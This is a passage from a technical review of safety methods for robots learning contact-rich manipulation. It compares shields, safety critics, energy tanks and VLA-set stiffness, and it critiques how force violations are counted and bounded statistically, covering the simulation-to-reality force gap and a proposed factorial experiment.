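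In the drawer test, OmniVIC translated "gently" into a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m, but force also depends on how far the arm's target lies beyond the surface. At 300 N/m, the arm presses with 3 N if the target is 10 mm beyond the surface and with 30 N if it is 100 mm beyond. The VLA model sets the target, so the arm can still push hard even when the stiffness suits the instruction.

The language models' prompts also conflict. OmniVIC's prompt recommends more stiffness in the direction of motion when the robot has to overcome resistance, while CompliantVLA-adaptor's recommends less stiffness in that direction and more across it. Extra stiffness in the direction of motion helps the robot close a sticky drawer but is dangerous if the resistance comes from someone's fingers, and a camera may not show the cause. The CompliantVLA-adaptor rule protects the fingers but may leave a sticky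 drawer open.

A shield cannot correct a language model's mistake in translating an instruction into a force limit. Suppose the model turns "press gently" into a limit of 30 N for the board that tolerates 15 N. For the 2 kg tool, the shield would then permit an approach at 0.15 m/s, twice the safe speed, and up to 30 N of pressing force. The board could break even though the shield worked perfectly and recorded no violations. If the model instead set the limit at 3 N and the connector needed 10 N to latch, the shield would prevent the insertion.

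Such errors matter in practice because, according to the survey, current models still misjudge forces, tolerances and where rules apply, and recordings of failed contacts are scarce. Tölle and colleagues suggest having a language model write the constraints before the robot starts, which would give an engineer time to check them.

The engineer could also fix a maximum force for each part and let the language model choose only lower values. A mistake would then usually stall the task instead of breaking the part. Some tasks need a minimum as well, since a robot that holds a glass too gently will drop it.

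### Reinforcement learning on real robots

In *ForceRFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues refined a pretrained policy on a real arm in September 2026 and gave it force readings from the wrist. They trained a VLA model on 50 demonstrations per task and then froze it. A small second network learned to correct the model's commands ten times a second, with each correction limited to 1 mm and 0.5 degrees per axis. The corrections started at zero, so the robot initially followed the frozen model's commands exactly.

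The small network trained on the robot for 30 minutes per task, during which a person could take over. It learned to imitate the person's corrections and learned from the results of its own actions. If a person rescued a trial, the robot's earlier actions received no credit for the success, so the rescue did not inflate their estimated value.

| Method | Plug insertion | Ring on peg | Whiteboard wiping |
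|---|---|---|---|
| VLA model without force readings | 7 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| VLA model with force readings | 12 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Corrections learned by imitation only | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| ForceRFT | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

With 30 trials per result, chance could explain ForceRFT's lead over imitation on any one task, but ForceRFT led on all three. Successful plug insertions fell from 25 to 19 when the correcting network and its value estimates received no force readings, even though the frozen model still received those readings.

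These results measure task success and provide little evidence of safety. The reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for pressing hard. Wang and colleagues report neither peak forces nor damaged parts. All five failed insertions ran out of time, so none ended in an emergency stop, but a plug may break at forces well below those that stop the arm.

The 1 mm cap keeps exploration close to the demonstrated motion. With a virtual spring of 1,000 N/m, a 1 mm correction adds at most 1 N along each axis. The cap does not limit the total force, because the frozen model may already have placed the target several centimetres inside the object.

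*FORCE* (2026), another method for refining VLA models, identifies uncontrolled exploration as a risk and leaves it to standard safety constraints to prevent. For contact tasks, one suitable constraint is HIL-SERL's cap on the distance between the arm and its target. The cap needs neither images nor a model of the task, so engineers could put it beneath a VLA model without retraining the VLA model. They would still have to choose a suitable maximum force and limit the approach speed separately.

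## How strong is the evidence, and what does each gain in safety cost?

Engineers have little basis for choosing between these measures, because researchers have tested them on different robots, tasks and limits. The type of evidence also varies. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and plain experimental results. The table compares the main measures.

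| Measure | Guarantee | Model needed | Violations needed for learning | Computing during use | Lost task performance | If the model or estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or cost limit | None during training, an average at best afterwards | None | Many | None extra | Robot may avoid contact if the penalty is too high | More violations, without warning |
| Pessimistic safety critic | Bounds too loose to use | None | Some, which people can stage | A few milliseconds per decision | Can stall in unfamiliar situations | Misses dangers unlike those in its data |
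| Learned recovery policy | Usually none | None, or a learned one | Hundreds of recorded steps in the main experiments | A critic check, more if it plans ahead | Small when well tuned | Takes over too late, or retreats in a harmful way |
| Barrier function | Hard, while its assumptions hold | Robot and contact | None, unless the barrier is learned | A small optimisation per cycle | Slow approach to uncertain surfaces | Can permit an impact above the limit |
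| Reachability or predictive shield | Hard, for errors within stated bounds | Robot, surroundings and error bounds | None | From 0.5 ms per check to a full optimisation | 7 to 41 per cent less motion in one test near people | Backup plan may fail |
| Filter learned from images | None for the real robot | Learned from recordings | Yes, including deliberate failures | Neural networks at every step | Little in the bag-lifting test | Acts too late on unfamiliar materials |
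| Energy tank | Limits energy, not force | None of the surface | None | One sum per cycle | Can stop long, gentle tasks | A budget set too high permits hard blows |

Most safety measures need either a model or violations to learn from. The energy tank needs neither, but it guarantees less. Even the hard guarantees are conditional. Kim and colleagues point out that force barriers usually rely on a simplified contact model, or on an observer that estimates and compensates for the difference between the model and the real surface.

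### What a prevented violation costs

One way to measure the tradeoff is to count the successful trials lost per violation prevented. In Nakamura and colleagues' block-lifting test, halving the safety critic's risk threshold prevented three topples but led to 30 fewer successful lifts, a loss of ten lifts per topple prevented. With the latent filter, the robot toppled eight fewer blocks and completed eight more lifts than with the penalised task policy. Because a toppled block also ends the attempt, a measure that detects real dangers can increase both safety and task success. Making a measure more cautious without improving its detection quickly reduces the number of successful trials.

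The main drawback of shields is delay. During the 2 kg tool's descent, knowing the board's height removed nearly all the delay. A better camera or a touch probe may therefore be a cheaper improvement than a more sophisticated shield.

Learned safety measures require data. Over three sessions, Shithil and Liu's full system had 123 fewer unsafe events than the version without a safety critic, but people first had to stage failures and steer recoveries by hand. That work is worthwhile if the robot plugs in the same connector for a year, but not if the product changes every week. In their review of factory uses, Parnada and colleagues conclude that research has significantly improved both cost and safety. They recommend more work on transferring knowledge between tasks and policies between robots, which could let several products benefit from the same staged failures.

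### Ratings without a common test

In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues rate six families of methods from 1 to 5 on six axes:

1. Guarantee strength runs from experimental results only to hard safety.
2. Model independence runs from needing an accurate model to needing none.
3. Online efficiency runs from heavy optimisation during use to very little computing.
4. Conservatism and tunability runs from very cautious methods with few settings to methods with an adjustable level of risk.
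5. Scalability runs from methods that struggle with many joints or contacts to methods that handle them in real time.
6. Data efficiency runs from data-hungry methods to those that need little data or help to collect it safely.

Two of the survey's authors scored each method independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. According to the survey, no unified benchmark tests the approaches on the same contact-rich task under matched conditions. The scores therefore synthesize results reported in separate papers, and the survey says they are not measurements.

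The scores are useful for a first selection but can't settle a close choice. The reachability safeguard RTS scores highly for its guarantee, but it was tested on simulated cars and drones that had to avoid all contact. The score describes what RTS achieves when its model is right, and the model is likely to be wrong for a socket with unknown friction. The fourth axis also combines two properties, so a shield whose margin is adjustable but always generous has no obvious score. The six families omit Lagrangian cost limits and pessimistic critics, which make up most of the conservative objectives.

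### What counts as a violation

The number of violations a study reports depends on how it counts them. In the CompliantVLA-adaptor simulations, Zhang and colleagues required three consecutive readings above 30 N so that spikes from sensor noise would not end a trial. This rule can also miss real impacts. The 2 kg tool's bounce lasts about 31 ms, so even if the force stayed above 30 N throughout, three readings would fit only if they were no more than about 15 ms apart.

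*SPECOLA* (2026), a tool that checks robot runs against written specifications, shows that most of a robot's successes can still break a force limit. When two VLA models had to press a stove button, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 49 times and π0.5 succeeded 50 times, but 42 and 47 of these successes, respectively, exceeded 140 N. A second rule allowed forces above 140 N for up to half a second, provided they never exceeded 280 N. This distinguishes a short spike from a sustained press, much as ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes free from clamped contact. However, the 140 N limit comes from a standard for protecting people, so it can't be used to judge whether the button would survive.

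Peak force shows how severe a violation was, which a count does not, since 16 N and 115 N each count as one violation of a 15 N limit. But the highest peak in 1,000 trials will usually exceed the highest in ten, even for the same policy, so comparisons need equal numbers of trials or a percentile, such as the force that 95 per cent of trials stay below. For contact with people, Mulkana and colleagues note that impulse, contact duration and contact area also affect comfort, but they leave these to future work.

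A robot can also keep its violation count low by doing nothing. The benchmark *MANIGUARD* (2026) calls a run "vacuously safe" if the robot never acts on the task, and reports violations separately for the runs in which it does. Suppose one policy touches the part in 20 of 100 trials and breaks the force limit in 10 of those 20, while another touches it in all 100 and breaks the limit in 15. The first policy has the lower overall violation rate, 10 per cent against 15 per cent, but it breaks the limit in half of the trials in which it touches the part.

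The intervention rate is harder to interpret because a low rate can mean either that the task policy behaves well or that the critic misses danger. It should therefore be reported with a violation count. The rate also depends on the unit counted. If a shield running at 250 Hz slows the tool for 0.4 seconds, it changes 100 commands, but this affects only four decisions of a 10 Hz policy, and an operator sees one intervention. In the drone benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, the rate also varied widely with what the training program stored, so it partly measures the training method.

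### Ranking policies by a ratio

Recovery RL's score, successes divided by violations with 1 added to each, can put the policy with more violations first.

| Policy | Successes in 100 trials | Violations in 100 trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 55 | 2 | 56/3 = 18.7 |
| Bold | 95 | 4 | 96/5 = 19.2 |

The bold policy achieves 40 more successes but commits two more violations. That trade is worthwhile if one violation is less serious than losing 20 successes, which may be true of damage to a cheap cable but is certainly not true of an injury to somebody's hand. Choosing between the policies by the ratio ignores how serious a violation is.

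The added 1 also means that scores from experiments of different lengths are not comparable. A policy that succeeds in 90 per cent of its trials and never breaks a limit scores 91 after 100 trials and 901 after 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues consider a combined score practical for tuning and for comparing many versions of a method. For final results, they recommend separately counting successful trials, trials with violations, and trials that were both successful and safe. They also ask researchers to report the severity of violations, the time taken, the variation between training runs, and how they tuned the method's settings.

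Safety rates also depend on which trials are in the denominator. *RATE* (2026), a method that uses touch sensors, reports the share of successful trials that were also gentle. A policy that succeeded only once in 100 attempts, but gently, would score 100 per cent on this measure and 1 per cent on *MANIGUARD*'s safe success rate, which divides by all trials. *RATE* avoids misleading readers by also reporting the ordinary success rate. It assesses gentleness by how far objects press into the soft sensor surface, and describes this depth as a proxy rather than a measurement of force.

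### What zero violations shows

If each trial has the same probability p of a violation and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works well for about 30 or more trials. A robot with a higher violation rate than this would have less than a one in twenty chance of completing the experiment without a violation.

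| Experiment | Trials, none with a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| ContactRL, handovers with people | 360 | 0.8% |
| SARA shield, force measurements | 100 | 3% |
| SRL-VIC, retrained policy on a real arm | 6 | 39% |
| OmniVIC, closing a drawer | 5 | 45% |

Six trials without a violation are therefore compatible with a robot that breaks its limit more than one time in three. Even the 360 handovers are compatible with eight violations in every 1,000. To lower the upper bound on the violation rate to 0.1 per cent, an experimenter would need about 3,000 trials without a violation, or 25 hours of testing at 30 seconds each.

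These limits are optimistic because repeated trials with one set-up are not fully independent. They share a calibration, a trained policy and often a part. If the gripper is 1 mm off-centre, every trial has the same error, and more trials on that robot provide no information about the next robot.

The ContactRL handovers came from only 12 people, with 30 handovers each, and a person who holds still once will probably do so again. The standard correction for this divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. With ρ = 0.1, the 360 handovers carry as much information as 92 independent ones, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 0.8 to 3.2 per cent. If each person's outcomes were always identical, the handovers would count as only 12 independent trials and the limit would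 be 22 per cent. An experiment with no violations can't be used to estimate ρ, so the correct limit lies somewhere between 0.8 and 22 per cent.

The measured forces strengthen the evidence for safety. All 360 handovers stayed below 10 N, a fifth of the 50 N limit, so ordinary variation is unlikely to push the force past the limit. A frozen sensor or a software fault could still do so, because such a failure may not resemble the successful trials.

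More trials with one policy also say little about the training method, because training runs can differ as widely as Zhang's Bresa runs did.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The survey by Zhang and colleagues treats Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym as the standard benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Safety-Gymnasium marks hazards in simulated navigation and manipulation tasks and penalises unsafe behaviour. Safe-control-gym adds constraints from control theory and lets designers supply partial knowledge of the system's equations, so it suits comparing learning methods with formal shields. But existing safety benchmarks have no standard test of contact force, and they include too few tasks that involve soft objects, tool use or several stages. Factory, a simulator for assembly, accurately models threading a nut onto a bolt, but the survey lists it as a test of contact skills,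 not safety.

The survey's literature search ended in August 2025, and benchmarks that score contact force have appeared since. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores contact force, how far the robot shifts objects it should leave alone, and how much it tilts the object it holds. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, success rates were close to the maximum, but safety varied between policies. Further training on the benchmark's safety labels made a policy with a nearly perfect success rate safer. This training compared pairs of successful runs, and a reward for success alone would have scored both runs in a pair the same.

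In some tasks, every policy that *SafeVLA-Bench* evaluated reached the goal through contact that the benchmark counts as a violation. The paper suggests that the task specification may need fixing instead of the policy. This is a difficulty for insertion, where a benchmark has to distinguish necessary from excessive pushing. *SafeVLA-Bench* sets its thresholds for whole families of constraints and does not calibrate them for each object. Moderate changes to the thresholds changed the violation rates but left the ranking of policies largely intact.

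*SafeVLA-Bench* and *SPECOLA* both score finished policies, so their results don't show how many parts a robot broke while it was learning. For a method that trains on real hardware, that damage matters as much as the safety of the finished policy.

### Forces in simulation and on the robot

Most of the violation counts for contact tasks come from simulation, and simulated forces can differ substantially from real ones. *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) sent the same three-tap command to a robot finger and to its model in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with matching starting position, control settings and motor limits. The two force traces still had a root-mean-square difference of 5.3 N, about a third of the circuit board's 15 N limit.

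The test covered one finger and one sequence of taps. The error measure also penalises differences in timing, so two identical taps at slightly different moments produce a large error even though their peaks are equal. The 5.3 N error therefore does not mean that real peaks were 5.3 N higher or lower than simulated ones, but it is a good reason not to equate simulated forces with real ones.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, traces the mismatch partly to simplified object shapes and poorly modelled stiffness, friction and bounce. Real motors also produce different forces from the same command. *Tacinf* (2026) measured grip forces both in simulation and on a robot. These differed from the forces its policies had predicted, which the paper attributes to the settings of the gripper's controller.

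Short impacts are especially hard to simulate accurately. According to *SafeVLA-Bench*, MuJoCo resolves contact once per time step, which smooths brief force peaks, and part of their size is an artefact of the simulator. The 2 kg tool's 31 ms bounce spans about 15 steps of 2 ms, enough to give a reasonable force curve. On a metal fixture with a stiffness of 2,000,000 N/m, the bounce lasts 3 ms and peaks at 200 N, so the simulator has only one or two steps to represent it.

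A modest error in force can greatly change the violation rate. Suppose a policy's peak forces in simulation are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 N and a standard deviation of 2 N. About 0.6 per cent of trials then exceed a 15 N limit. If the real forces are 3 N higher, 16 per cent of trials exceed it, about 25 times as many.

Simulation may rank policies correctly even when its absolute numbers are wrong. *Tacinf* checks this by running eight policy variants in simulation and in the real world and calculating how well the two sets of scores agree. Studies of safe learning could do the same with violation rates. Until they do, a simulated comparison is reasonable evidence that one method is gentler than another, but weak evidence that either stays within a force limit in newtons.

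### An experiment that would separate the measures

Results from the combined systems don't show how much each part contributes. Adding the parts one at a time does not fully answer this, because the measured effect of each part depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a plain policy breaks the limit in 30 of 100 trials, recovery alone cuts this to 12, a shield alone to 3, and both together to 2. The shield prevents 27 violations if it is added first, but only 10 if it is added after recovery.

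A factorial experiment avoids this by testing every combination. Each of the three measures is either on or off, which gives eight versions of the robot:

- The objective is either the task reward alone or the same reward with a Lagrangian limit on the highest force since the last decision.
- Recovery is either absent or consists of a safety critic and a recovery policy trained on the same staged failures.
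- The shield is either absent or consists of a cap on approach speed and a force barrier running at 1,000 Hz.

All eight versions should insert the same connector with the same impedance controller, demonstrations and training time. The versions without recovery should also receive the staged failures as training data, so that the benefit of extra data isn't mistaken for a benefit of recovery. Those failures and everything the robot breaks during training count towards the total number of violations.

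The socket should sit on a spring of known stiffness with its own force sensor, read at least 1,000 times a second. If the researchers used the shield's sensor instead, a faulty reading could both cause a violation and hide it. Cheap, replaceable pins would let them test the unshielded versions without ruining the fixture. They should also test the versions in random order, so that worn pins or a drifting sensor don't favour one of them.

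Each version needs several training runs, say ten. The researchers need about 600 test trials on each side of a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 5 and 2 per cent. Because the design is factorial, four of the eight versions have a shield and four do not, and the same trials can be used to compare the objectives and the recovery policies. With ten runs per version, 15 test trials per run are enough if the trials are independent. Trials from one run resemble each other, so 600 is a minimum, and extra training runs would help more than extra trials with the same policies. Measuring how the safety methods interact would take even more trials.

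The first round of tests would use each robot as trained. In the second, the researchers would switch off recovery and the shield to see what the task policy had learned by itself. In the third, they would switch both back on, raise the socket by 1 mm and replace the spring with one four times as stiff, without updating the shield's model. If a training run takes an hour and a test trial takes 30 seconds, the 80 runs and 3,600 trials would occupy a robot for about 110 hours, plus time for resets and new pins.
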